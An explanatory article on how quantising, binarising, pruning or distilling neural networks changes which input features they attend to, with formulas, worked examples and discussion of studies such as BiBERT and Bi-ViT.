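# How compressing a neural network changes which input features it attends to, and how to detect the change

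## Compression, attention, and three meanings of "what a network attends to"

Neural network compression shrinks a trained network so that it needs less memory, time and energy to run. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training fixes some of the numbers used, called weights, and the network computes the others, called activations, for each input. The weights can take up a lot of memory. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them, which take up about 350 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, according to *A Survey on Transformer Compression* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Compression lets developers put networks on phones and cameras, and makes them cheaper to run elsewhere.

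Engineers usually judge a compressed network by its accuracy, but the parts of the input that produce its answers can change while the answers stay the same. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) shows heat maps of the regions that mattered most to several image classifiers in one photograph of a bicycle and its rider, before and after compression to 8 bits. For ResNet18, the highlighted area spread a little and the prediction stayed the same. The map for EfficientNet-B0 changed more. It was concentrated on the bicycle's frame before compression and covered a wider area afterwards, and the confidence fell from 0.924 to 0.539. The task had only two classes, so if 0.539 is still the score for "bicycle", the predicted label did not change and accuracy would be unaffected.

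Interpreting a case like this requires some knowledge of how compression changes the numbers inside a network and what a heat map measures.

### How compression changes a network's numbers

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits. With b bits a computer can distinguish 2ᵇ values: 256 for 8 bits, 16 for 4. The usual method lays an evenly spaced grid over the range that the numbers cover and moves each number to the nearest grid point. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, write it in two steps:

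x_int = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

x̂ = s · (x_int − z)

Here x is the original number and s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring grid points. The zero-point z is an integer offset that puts zero exactly on the grid, and the clamp cuts off anything outside the range. The hardware stores and multiplies the integer x_int, which represents x̂. Rounding moves a number by at most half a step, s/2. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of four and, according to the same white paper, the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of sixteen.

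The table shows the effect on four weights, using signed integers and setting z to zero. It also includes two other kinds of compression, binarisation and pruning.

| Original weight | 8 bits, s = 0.007 | 4 bits, s = 0.12 | 1 bit, scale 0.325 | Smallest half pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.833 | 0.84 | 0.325 | 0.83 |
| 0.31 | 0.308 | 0.36 | 0.325 | 0.31 |
| −0.12 | −0.119 | −0.12 | −0.325 | 0 |
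| 0.04 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |

Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the weights, but rounding to 4 bits turns the smallest one into zero. A single large weight makes the rounding worse for all the others. If a fifth weight of 2.0 joined the group, a 4-bit grid would either clip it to 0.84 or need a step of about 0.29, which would also round the −0.12 to zero. Nagel and colleagues call this a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error. One remedy is to give each output channel of a layer its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the grid for its own channel.

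Binarisation is quantisation to one bit. It replaces each number with its sign times a shared scale, x̂ = α · sign(x) in the notation of *BinaryAttention* (Xiao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). The scale in the table is the mean of the absolute values, which minimises the squared error. The weights 0.83 and 0.04 become the same number, even though one is about twenty times the other.

Pruning removes weights. In the common magnitude-based form, the engineer picks a rate and deletes that share of the weights, starting with the smallest in absolute value. The last column of the table is in this sense the opposite of binarisation, since magnitude alone decides which weights survive. *Vision Transformers on the Edge* (Saha and Xu, 2025) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole channels, layers or other components and suits ordinary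 hardware better. Some methods for image models also prune the input, dropping or merging image patches that score as uninformative while the network is running. In those models, compression changes what the network can attend to, apart from any change in the weights.

Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In the simplest variant, the student learns only to match the teacher's final predictions, so it can reach them using different parts of the input. Some later methods also penalise differences between the student's internal attention and the teacher's. Engineers often combine distillation with pruning or quantisation to recover lost accuracy.

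Weight-only quantisation rounds the stored weights and leaves the activations in higher precision, while weight-and-activation quantisation rounds both. W4A4, for instance, means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. *PhaseQuant* (2026) explains that activations are harder to round well because they depend on the input and vary across tokens and layers. Weight-only quantisation disturbs attention indirectly, by changing the weights that produce the activations used to compute it. Rounding the activations can also degrade them directly.

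Quantisation methods also differ in when the rounding happens. Post-training quantisation rounds a finished network, usually with the help of a calibration set, a few sample inputs used to estimate the range of the activations. Nagel and colleagues found that in most cases this is enough to reach 8 bits with close to the original accuracy. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding while the network continues to train, so that the weights can adapt to it. This requires training data and far more computation, which is why *D²Quant* (2026) still presents post-training methods as the less resource-intensive choice for large language models.

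At low precision, compressing a network after training can give much lower accuracy than training it with the rounding in place, as results from 2023 compiled by Tang and colleagues show. At full precision, the image classifier DeiT-S labels 79.85 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly. With 4-bit weights and activations, its accuracy was 69.03 per cent using RepQ-ViT, a post-training method, and 81.10 per cent using OFQ, which trains with the rounding in place. OFQ's improvement over the original shows that it did more than round the weights. Training also changed them, and the network may now use the input differently.

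### Queries, keys, values and attention weights

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced, a token is a small square patch of the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 tokens. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

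Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and the comparison determines in what proportions it mixes their values. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gave the version now in general use. Written out for a single token i, with query qᵢ, keys kⱼ, values vⱼ and d entries in each query and key, it is:

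Pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

yᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, called the attention score, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries. The exponentials and the division that follows them make up the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. These shares, Pᵢⱼ, are the attention weights, and the output yᵢ is the average of the value vectors weighted by them. Attention weights are distinct from the weights learned in training. Each transformer layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices, so a single picture can yield hundreds of different attention maps.

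Because softmax uses an exponential, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. If one query's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d, softmax turns them into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores are halved to 1, 0.5 and 0, the shares become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. This change is flattening, which spreads attention more evenly but keeps the ranking the same. In an attention shift, by contrast, other tokens come to receive the most attention.

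The dot product of two vectors is the product of their norms (lengths) and the cosine of the angle between them. Queries and keys with larger norms therefore sharpen attention. Binarisation discards these norms, which can flatten attention, a risk that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Attention weights, attribution maps and causal dependence

Attention weights are the most literal meaning of "what the network attends to". They are easy to read out and require no estimation. But each set describes one head in one layer, and many networks have none. The classifiers in the bicycle example are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and have no queries or keys, so people mean something else when they talk about the "attention" of such a network.

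When researchers describe what a network attends to, they usually mean an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to one output. Many methods produce such maps, and three recur in the literature on compression.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a small grid of activations called a feature map. The method computes how strongly the score for the chosen class responds to changes in each feature map and averages that response over the grid. It then adds the feature maps together, weighting each by its average, and keeps only the positive part of the sum. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the original paper's networks, and omits evidence against the class.

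LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the network's output for each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and use the model's coefficients as the attributions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still describes essentially the same method, consisting of segmentation, perturbation and a surrogate model.

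Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and accumulate, for each pixel i, the sensitivity of the output F along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path.

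The third meaning is causal dependence. To establish it, an experimenter changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. If a classifier stops labelling an image "cow" when someone replaces the meadow behind the cow with a beach, its output depended on the meadow. The meadow would be an unintended feature, a cue that the designers did not want the model to use. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from text, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and labelled 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly. LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the class "Atheism". The LIME result suggests a causal dependence, which could be tested directly by removing the word and running the classifier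 again.

The deletion test is a common way to check an attribution map by intervening on the input. Researchers erase the pixels the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and record how fast the network's confidence falls. The insertion test does the reverse, restoring those pixels to a blurred copy of the image.

### Why the three can disagree

Attention weights do not reflect the value vectors they multiply. If a token receives a weight of 0.6 but its value vector has norm 0.1, it contributes a vector of norm 0.06 to the output. A token with half that weight and a value vector of norm 2 contributes a vector ten times as large. Later layers can amplify or cancel these contributions. A token's position also does not reliably indicate its content, because after the first layer the vector at one image patch's position already contains information from the other patches.

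A method that relies only on the gradient at the input fails in another way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no importance, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Rounding a network's activations makes this worse, because the output becomes a staircase whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient-based map of such a network has to use a substitute gradient that ignores the rounding. Rounding activations is also a problem for integrated gradients, because the proof that its attributions add up to the change in output requires a function without jumps. Quantising only the weights does not add this problem, because the output remains a smooth enough function of the input.

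Sometimes there is no unique answer. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, credits half to each. Intervening on the inputs doesn't settle the matter either, because reducing the second input from 3 to 2 changes nothing, while reducing it to 0 reduces the output to 0.

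Interventions can also mislead, because an image with grey or black holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of altering the data from faults of the network and faults of the attribution method. LIME has the same problem, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. If a model calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", greying out superpixels will never reveal this, because the tone covers the whole image.

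Integrated gradients has what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the property that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal attributions, whatever their internals. LIME has it too, apart from its random sampling, because it uses only outputs. If a network and its compressed version produce different integrated-gradients maps with the same baseline, this is therefore evidence that they compute different functions, even if they predict the same label for every example in a test set. Attention weights and Grad-CAM maps can differ between two networks that behave identically, because both depend on internal quantities.

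### Measuring how far two maps agree

Most studies reduce the comparison of two maps to a few numbers. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the values of the two maps, paired by position, follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. Adding a constant to one map, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the correlation.

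Attention entropy measures how evenly one query spreads its attention over N tokens: H = −Σⱼ Pⱼ log₂ Pⱼ. It is zero when one token receives all the attention and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all tokens receive equal attention. For 196 image patches, the maximum is about 7.6 bits. Studies tend to report entropy averaged over queries, heads and layers, and this average can stay constant while attention becomes more concentrated in some heads and more even in others.

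Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked tokens or pixels in each map, counting how many appear in both lists. Some authors divide that count by k to get the shared fraction. Others, including Rabbi and colleagues, divide the number of pixels marked in both maps by the number marked in at least one, which gives the intersection-over-union.

These measures respond to different changes. In the example with three tokens, halving the scores raises the entropy from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58. But the correlation between the two sets of attention weights is still 0.99, and the order of the tokens is unchanged, so the top-k overlap is perfect and a study that reported only overlap would miss the flattening. If compression had instead swapped the weights of the first and last tokens, the most attended token would have changed but the entropy would not, so a study that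 reported only entropy would miss the shift in attention.

Overlap scores also need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of k tokens out of N share on average a fraction k/N of their entries, which is about 5 per cent for the top 10 of 196 patches and 50 per cent for the top half of any list. Intersection-over-union gives lower values for the same partial overlap. If two unrelated maps each mark 20 per cent of the pixels, they coincide on average on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the image and together cover 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36 of it, so their expected intersection-over-union is about 0.04/0.36 = 0.11, compared with a shared fraction of 0.20. A shared fraction of one half corresponds to an intersection-over-union of one third.

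Random masks are a lenient standard. Photographers tend to center the subject, and heat maps consist of smooth blobs, so the maps of two unrelated networks could well overlap more than chance predicts. Some methods also can't produce perfect agreement. LIME draws its altered images at random, so two runs on the same unchanged network will give somewhat different maps. A difference between the original and the compressed network is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this noise floor.

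## Theory: what is lost when queries and keys are reduced to signs

Reducing queries and keys to their signs removes the lengths of the vectors and the relative sizes of their entries from the attention scores. Either loss can change which token receives the most attention. Researchers disagree about how much of the original attention pattern the signs preserve, partly because some of the theory concerns averages, while an attention shift concerns particular tokens in a particular image or sentence.

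### Norms and angles

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *BVT-IMA*, use the decomposition of the attention score into norms and angle, ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ, to explain why a binarised vision transformer attends to different image patches from the original. With shared scales α_q for queries and α_k for keys, every binarised query has norm α_q√d and every binarised key has norm α_k√d, whatever the token. The score becomes

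α_q α_k d cos θ = α_q α_k (2n − d)

where θ is now the angle between the two sign vectors and n is the number of entries in which their signs agree. Only the angle still varies. Wang and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the constant norms may be one reason for the attention shift. They also point out that the later steps can't reorder the tokens. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and so does cutting the attention weights to 0 or 1, except that it creates ties.

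The argument needs one more step, because the two norms have different effects. For a single query q, the ratio of the attention weights of tokens A and B is

P_A / P_B = exp( ‖q‖ (‖k_A‖ cos θ_A − ‖k_B‖ cos θ_B) / √d )

The query's norm is positive and multiplies the whole bracket, so it can change the size of the gap between two tokens' scores but not which score is higher. *Norm×Direction* (2025) compares it to a temperature setting, which controls only how sharp attention is. Key norms are inside the bracket and differ between tokens, so they can change the order. *QUEST* (2026) states that the most attended token depends on both the key's norm and its alignment with the query. Losing the query norms can therefore flatten or sharpen attention, but an attention shift requires a change in the keys' norms or in the angles.

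Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HHR*, reach the same conclusion for language models. They study hash-based retrieval, which speeds up processing long texts by comparing sign codes first and computing full attention only for the keys that match best. This method wrongly selects short keys that point in the query's direction but have low scores, and it misses long keys that point elsewhere but have high scores.

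Sign vectors also produce many ties, because n can take only d + 1 values. With 64 entries per vector, the 196 patches of an image have at most 65 different scores. *BiBERT* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which binarises the language model BERT, shows that the scores follow a binomial distribution if positive and negative signs are equally likely. For 64 entries, about 74 per cent of the scores before scaling then fall between −8 and 8, so roughly 145 of the 196 patches would share the nine possible values in that range.

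### Two worked examples

Two small examples isolate the effects of losing a vector's norm and losing the relative sizes of its entries. Both use vectors with four entries, so the scores are divided by √4 = 2 before softmax, and both set the shared scales to 1. A different scale would change the attention percentages but not the ranking of the keys.

In the first example, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), key A is (2, 2, 2, −2) and key B is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In the second, the query is (3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), key A is (2, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and key B is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

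| | Key norm | Cosine | Score | Attention weight | Key norm (signs) | Cosine (signs) | Score (signs) | Attention weight (signs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, A | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 73% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 27% |
| Example 1, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 73% |
| Example 2, A | 2.01 | 0.98 | 5.94 | 94% | 2 | −0.5 | −2 | 5% |
| Example 2, B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 6% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 95% |

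In the first example, the entries of each vector all have the same absolute value, so taking signs changes the norms but not the angles. Key A was four times as long as key B, which more than made up for its wider angle with the query. Once both keys have the same norm, key B scores higher, and the two attention weights swap. Storing each vector's norm separately and multiplying it back in would restore the original scores.

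The query's norm does not affect the order, only how concentrated the attention weights are. If the query were (4, 4, 4, 4), A's original weight would be 98 per cent instead of 73. The signs would be the same, so binarisation would give both queries the same attention weights.

The second example fails for a different reason. Nearly all of A's score comes from the first entry, where query and key are both large. In the other three entries, query and key have opposite signs but the values are tiny. Binarisation gives every entry equal weight, so the three small disagreements outweigh the one large agreement, and A's cosine falls from 0.98 to −0.5. Restoring the norms raises A's attention weight only from 5 to 14 per cent, because the angle is still wrong.

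Vectors like these are plausible in language models. Liu and colleagues found keys dominated by a few outlier dimensions. In *QJL*, Zandieh, Daliri and Han (2024) also found that certain fixed entries of the keys are much larger than the rest in the deeper layers, though not in the first ones. Neither result shows how common the problem is in vision transformers.

Rotating the query and keys together can reduce the loss within coordinates, because it spreads large entries over several coordinates while leaving every full-precision score unchanged. One suitable rotation turns the query of the second example into (1.8, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4), key A into (0.85, 1.05, 1.05, 1.05) and key B into (0.2, 0, 0, 0). A's signs now match the query's in all four coordinates. B has three zeros, whose signs are a matter of convention, and if they count as positive, the two keys tie. Multiplying by the original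 norms then returns A's attention weight to about 94 per cent. The error from keeping only signs therefore depends partly on the coordinate system.

### Does the norm measure information?

Wang and colleagues give the norm a further interpretation. They model a query's entries as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a single standard deviation σ, and add up the negative logarithms of the entries' probability densities. The result, which they call the information quantity, is

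I(q) = ‖q‖² / (2σ²) + d log(√(2π) σ)

The second term is the same for every token, so longer vectors have a larger information quantity. If this is right, a binarised network can no longer distinguish informative tokens from uninformative ones.

But the formula measures how improbable a vector is under the assumed distribution, not how useful it is for the task, and it does not use the correct label. A query q and its opposite −q have the same information quantity, although they favour opposite keys. An unusual patch of background could have a larger value than a typical patch of the object the network should recognise. Wang and colleagues also treat the product of the query's and key's norms as the information quantity of the query-key score, whereas the information in independent events normally adds up.

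The link between norm and rarity also depends on all entries sharing one σ. If each entry m has its own standard deviation σₘ, the part of the formula that varies between tokens becomes Σₘ qₘ² / (2σₘ²), which need not increase with the norm. For example, if a vector has two entries with standard deviations 10 and 1, the sum is 0.5 for (10, 0), which has norm 10, and 4.5 for (0, 3), which has norm 3, so the shorter vector is rarer. The keys of language models break the shared-σ assumption in this way because they have outlier entries.

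There is also direct evidence against treating a large key norm as a sign of importance in language models. *A Simple and Effective L₂ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (Devoto et al., 2024) found that keys with low norms, such as those of the marker that opens a text and the full stop, often receive more attention. The decomposition allows for this, because increasing a key's norm lowers its score when its cosine with the query is negative. *Q-Filters* (Godey et al., 2025) explains the pattern by the geometry of queries and keys, which favour certain shared directions, without referring to information content.

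These objections don't refute the narrower argument that removing key norms can cause an attention shift, because the norms affect the order of tokens whether or not they measure information.

### Cutting attention weights to 0 or 1

Some methods also binarise the attention weights after softmax. These weights are all positive, so taking their signs would turn every one into 1. Qin and colleagues point out that this destroys all the information in the weights, because every token then counts the same and the binarised values have zero entropy. They instead assign 1 to tokens with a score of at least zero and 0 to the others. Under their assumptions, the binary scores are distributed symmetrically around zero, so this rule keeps a little over half of the tokens.

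Other methods apply a learned threshold to the attention weights. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the method sets every weight of at least 0.15 to 0.3 and the rest to 0. The new weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the first token, which had almost three times the weight of the second, now has the same weight.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-Fidelity Differential-information Driven Binary Vision Transformer*, identify a further consequence. Ordinary attention weights sum to one, so the output for token i can be rewritten as

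yᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (vⱼ − vᵢ)

In this form, attention outputs a token's own value plus the weighted differences between the other tokens' values and its own. If all the values are identical, the differences are zero and the output equals the token's own value. This form no longer holds when the weights are reduced to 0 or 1, because they no longer sum to one. If token i retains itself, the output becomes vᵢ plus the sum of the other retained values. With two other retained tokens and identical values, the output is three times the original unless a scale factor corrects it.

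A milder version of this loss occurs when engineers approximate softmax with a few discrete levels. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) studies a function that rounds each score to the nearest point on a grid before taking the exponential. One setting divides the range from the highest score to 6 below it into four intervals, so the grid points are 1.5 apart. Two scores that differ by almost 1.5 can round to the same point and receive the same attention weight, although exact softmax would make one weight up to 4.5 times the other. Like the cut to 0 or 1, this rounding can make different scores equal but never reverses their order.

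### The argument that signs preserve enough

Xiao and colleagues, whose method binarises queries and keys but keeps the attention weights in 8 bits, offer a theoretical argument that binary attention can work. It rests on a result about pairs of normally distributed numbers. Suppose x and y have mean zero and correlation ρ. The probability that both are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

By symmetry, both are negative with the same probability. The product of their signs is 1 when the signs agree and −1 otherwise, so its average is

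E[sign(x) sign(y)] = (2/π) arcsin ρ

For example, a correlation of ρ = 0.5 gives an average of 1/3. The average rises steadily with ρ, so knowing the average is enough to recover ρ.

Xiao and colleagues apply this to every pair consisting of one query entry and one key entry. If all entries of the query and the key together follow a normal distribution with mean zero, then

E[sign(q) sign(k)ᵀ] = (2/π) arcsin C

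where C is the table of correlations between query entries and key entries. They conclude that signs preserve the covariance structure of queries and keys, and call the theorem a guarantee for the performance of binary attention.

The theorem supports a weaker claim, because C contains only correlations, which are covariances divided by standard deviations. Neither C nor the signs contain information about how large the entries are, and losing this information can change even the average score. In an example with two-entry vectors, the first entries of the query and key both have a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.3. The second entries both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The average full-precision score is 100 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 29.5, while the average score of the signs is 0.19 − 0.33 = −0.14. The average score changes from strongly positive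 to slightly negative even though all the theorem's assumptions hold.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about how a query ranks the tokens in a given image, because it averages over random draws of queries and keys, while each token in an image has one particular key. Both worked examples above are compatible with the theorem. Xiao and colleagues add that the covariance matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix of all scores between tokens, but eigenvalues do not determine which token a query scores highest. A score matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and so does one with rows (1, 5) and (0, 3). The first token attends most to itself under the first matrix and to the second token under the other.

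Signs preserve the ranking of keys only in part. In one attention head of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues used sign codes to pick the top tenth of keys, and recovered 31.1 per cent of the keys that ranked there by exact score. A projection trained for the purpose raised this to 47.5 per cent. Random picks would recover about 10 per cent, so the codes carry some information about the ranking, but even with the trained projection they miss more than half of the top keys. Xiao and colleagues compared the 100 most attended tokens after retraining, and found that 77 per cent matched in one of the two layers they tested and 73 per cent in the other.

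If all query and key entries are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the scale that minimises squared error is about 0.80 times that standard deviation. The binary scores then vary only 64 per cent as much as the originals, which flattens attention. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would typically shrink to about 1.28, 0.64 and 0, changing the attention weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15. *TurboQuant* (2025) makes the general point that quantisers designed to minimise squared error can give biased dot products, especially at low bit widths.

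Another argument for using signs is that some models already work largely without norms. In QKNorm, which Xiao and colleagues describe as common practice, the network scales every query and key to length one before comparing them. Attention then depends only on angles, so binarisation has no varying norms to remove. *QUEST* reports that such models train stably, although all their tokens must share the same sharpness, which limits what attention can express. These models show that a transformer can learn to do without norms, but not that a model trained with norms can lose them afterwards without changing what it attends to. Binarisation also discards the relative sizes of a vector's coordinates, even if the vector is normalised first. If the vectors in the second example are scaled to length one, A is still ahead before binarisation and behind afterwards.

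*Hamming Attention Distillation* (2025) argues that binary queries and keys might still support expressive look-ups, because attention is mathematically close to modern Hopfield networks, a type of memory that retrieves stored patterns by similarity. The number of binary patterns these networks can address grows exponentially with the number of bits. With 64 bits there are about 18 billion billion possible codes, far more than any text needs. This is a reason to expect that training can find good binary keys, but it doesn't show that taking the signs of an existing model's keys will produce good ones.

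Signs can reproduce individual scores if the method keeps some of the magnitudes. Zandieh and colleagues multiply each key by a random matrix S with m rows, store the signs of the result together with the key's norm, and leave the query unquantised. They then estimate the score as

√(π/2) / m · ‖k‖ · (Sq)·sign(Sk)

For any fixed query and key, the average of this estimate over random choices of S equals q·k, whatever the distribution of queries and keys. If both vectors were reduced to signs, the same method would give an unbiased estimate only of the angle between them.

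A single random matrix still produces errors. Zandieh and colleagues prove that the error stays below ε‖q‖‖k‖ with probability at least 1 − δ if m, the number of signs per key, is at least (4/3)(1 + ε)/ε² · log(2/δ). To keep the error within 10 per cent of ‖q‖‖k‖ with 99 per cent probability, the bound requires 777 signs per key. For keys with 128 entries, that is about six bits per entry rather than one, though this is a worst-case figure and fewer may be enough in practice.

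### Why rounding to more bits is different

Rounding queries and keys to 8 or 4 bits also changes the scores, but the spacing of the rounding grid limits the change. Suppose no score changes by more than E. In the worst case, the higher of two scores falls by E and the lower rises by E, so rounding can reverse the order of two tokens only if their original scores differ by less than 2E.

The size of E follows from the half-step limit on rounding. If the queries' grid has step s_q, the keys' grid has step s_k and no entry is clipped, the error in a score is at most

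(s_q/2) Σₘ|kₘ| + (s_k/2) Σₘ|qₘ| + d s_q s_k / 4

In the first worked example, 8-bit grids that just cover the entries have steps of about 0.008 for the query and 0.016 for the keys. The largest possible error in a score is 0.063, so only keys whose scores differ by less than 0.13 could change places. The scores of A and B differ by 2, so they keep their order. With 4-bit grids, the largest possible error rises to about 1.18, and the rule no longer excludes a reversal. No reversal occurs, however, because the rounded vectors give A a score of 4 and B a score of 2.29.

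The same rule applies to signs, but it excludes far fewer reversals. In the first example, binarisation changes both scores by 2, so it could reverse the order of keys whose scores differ by up to 4. The error also grows without limit as an entry gets larger, as it does for clipped entries in ordinary quantisation.

Even 8-bit rounding can reorder tokens whose scores are nearly equal. If the scores of 196 patches are spread over a range of 6, neighbours in the ranking differ by 0.03 on average. Rounding can swap tokens near the cut-off of a top-k list and lower the overlap, although the attention weights have hardly changed. With four entries per vector and an error of at most 0.063 in each score, no attention weight changes by more than about 7 per cent of its value. A fall in top-k overlap after 8-bit quantisation is therefore weak evidence of an attention shift unless the tokens that changed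 places had clearly different attention weights.

Weight-only quantisation lets the norms of queries and keys vary between tokens, even when it reduces the weights to one bit. If every weight is +α or −α but the token's vector keeps its full precision, the entries of the query can still take many different values, and its norm still depends on the token. This holds even when an earlier step gives all token vectors roughly the same length, because the weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. Rounding the weights may still reverse the order of tokens with similar scores, but the argument from constant norms applies only when the queries and keys themselves are binarised. Qin and colleagues report that binarising activations reduces BERT's accuracy far more than binarising its weights.

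## Experiments that binarise a transformer and then repair it

The arguments from norms and angles show that binary queries and keys can change which tokens receive the most attention, but not how often this happens in a trained network or how much harm it does. Most of the experimental evidence comes from engineers who wanted an accurate binary network. They binarised a transformer, looked for the cause of the fall in accuracy, added a component to remove that cause and retrained the network. If accuracy recovered, they took this as support for their diagnosis. This inference is risky because a component can raise accuracy for other reasons.

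### BiBERT: attention that selects nothing

Qin and colleagues started with a version of BERT with one-bit weights, word embeddings and activations. Its accuracy was 77.6 per cent on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 93.2 per cent at full precision. To find where binarisation reduced accuracy most, they returned one part of the network at a time to full precision. Restoring attention raised accuracy by 11.5 points. Restoring each of the two layers of the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention, raised it by 2.2 and 5.5 points respectively.

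The sign function turned every attention weight into 1, so the network attended to all tokens equally rather than shifting its attention from some tokens to others. BiBERT, the repaired network, instead converts attention scores to 0 or 1 with a cut-off at zero.

Making the weights differ again was not enough to restore the network's performance. Qin and colleagues also tried a simpler repair that put the cut-off at the median, which gives the binary weights the highest possible entropy. This raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 50.4 to 52.1, while the full-precision network scored 83.9. Maximum entropy only makes high and low weights equally common, so the high weights can still be on the wrong tokens.

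BiBERT's second change is to distillation. The binary network is usually trained to copy the attention scores of the full-precision network. Removing this requirement improved accuracy by 0.8 points on SST-2 and by 1.1 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, even though copying the scores seems the most direct way to preserve attention. Qin and colleagues explain that copying can push entries in the wrong direction. Suppose an entry is 0.4 in the binary network before the network takes its sign, and 0.7 in the original. The entry should increase, but its sign is 1, which is larger than 0.7, so training pushes it down. For normally distributed entries, they calculate that this happens 14.4 per cent of the time with one bit and 3.3 per cent with four. Copying the scores also could not help much in that network because every attention weight became 1 whatever the scores were,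 so the scores had no effect on the output.

BiBERT instead copies the similarities among queries, among keys and among values. On QQP, the new attention alone raised accuracy from 73.2 to 74.9 per cent, and the new distillation alone raised it to 75.3. Together they raised it to 84.8, and the GLUE average rose to 63.2. Most of the QQP gain therefore came from combining the two changes, and not all of it can count as evidence about attention. Qin and colleagues show that one head's attention pattern looks similar in BiBERT and the original model for a sample input, but this illustrates the similarity without measuring it.

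### Bi-ViT: disordered rankings

Binarisation harmed vision transformers more. In *Bi-ViT*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested DeiT-Tiny, which labels 72.2 per cent of ImageNet images correctly at full precision, 59.0 per cent with 2-bit weights and activations, and 6.6 per cent with a standard one-bit method. Shorter training runs of 50 epochs (passes through the training data) again suggested that attention is especially sensitive to binarisation. In these runs, the full-precision network reached 55.2 per cent accuracy, and a network with a binary attention module and a full-precision feed-forward network reached 4.4 per cent. When they binarised the feed-forward network and the attention module's weights but left the module's activations at full precision, accuracy was 26.3 per cent.

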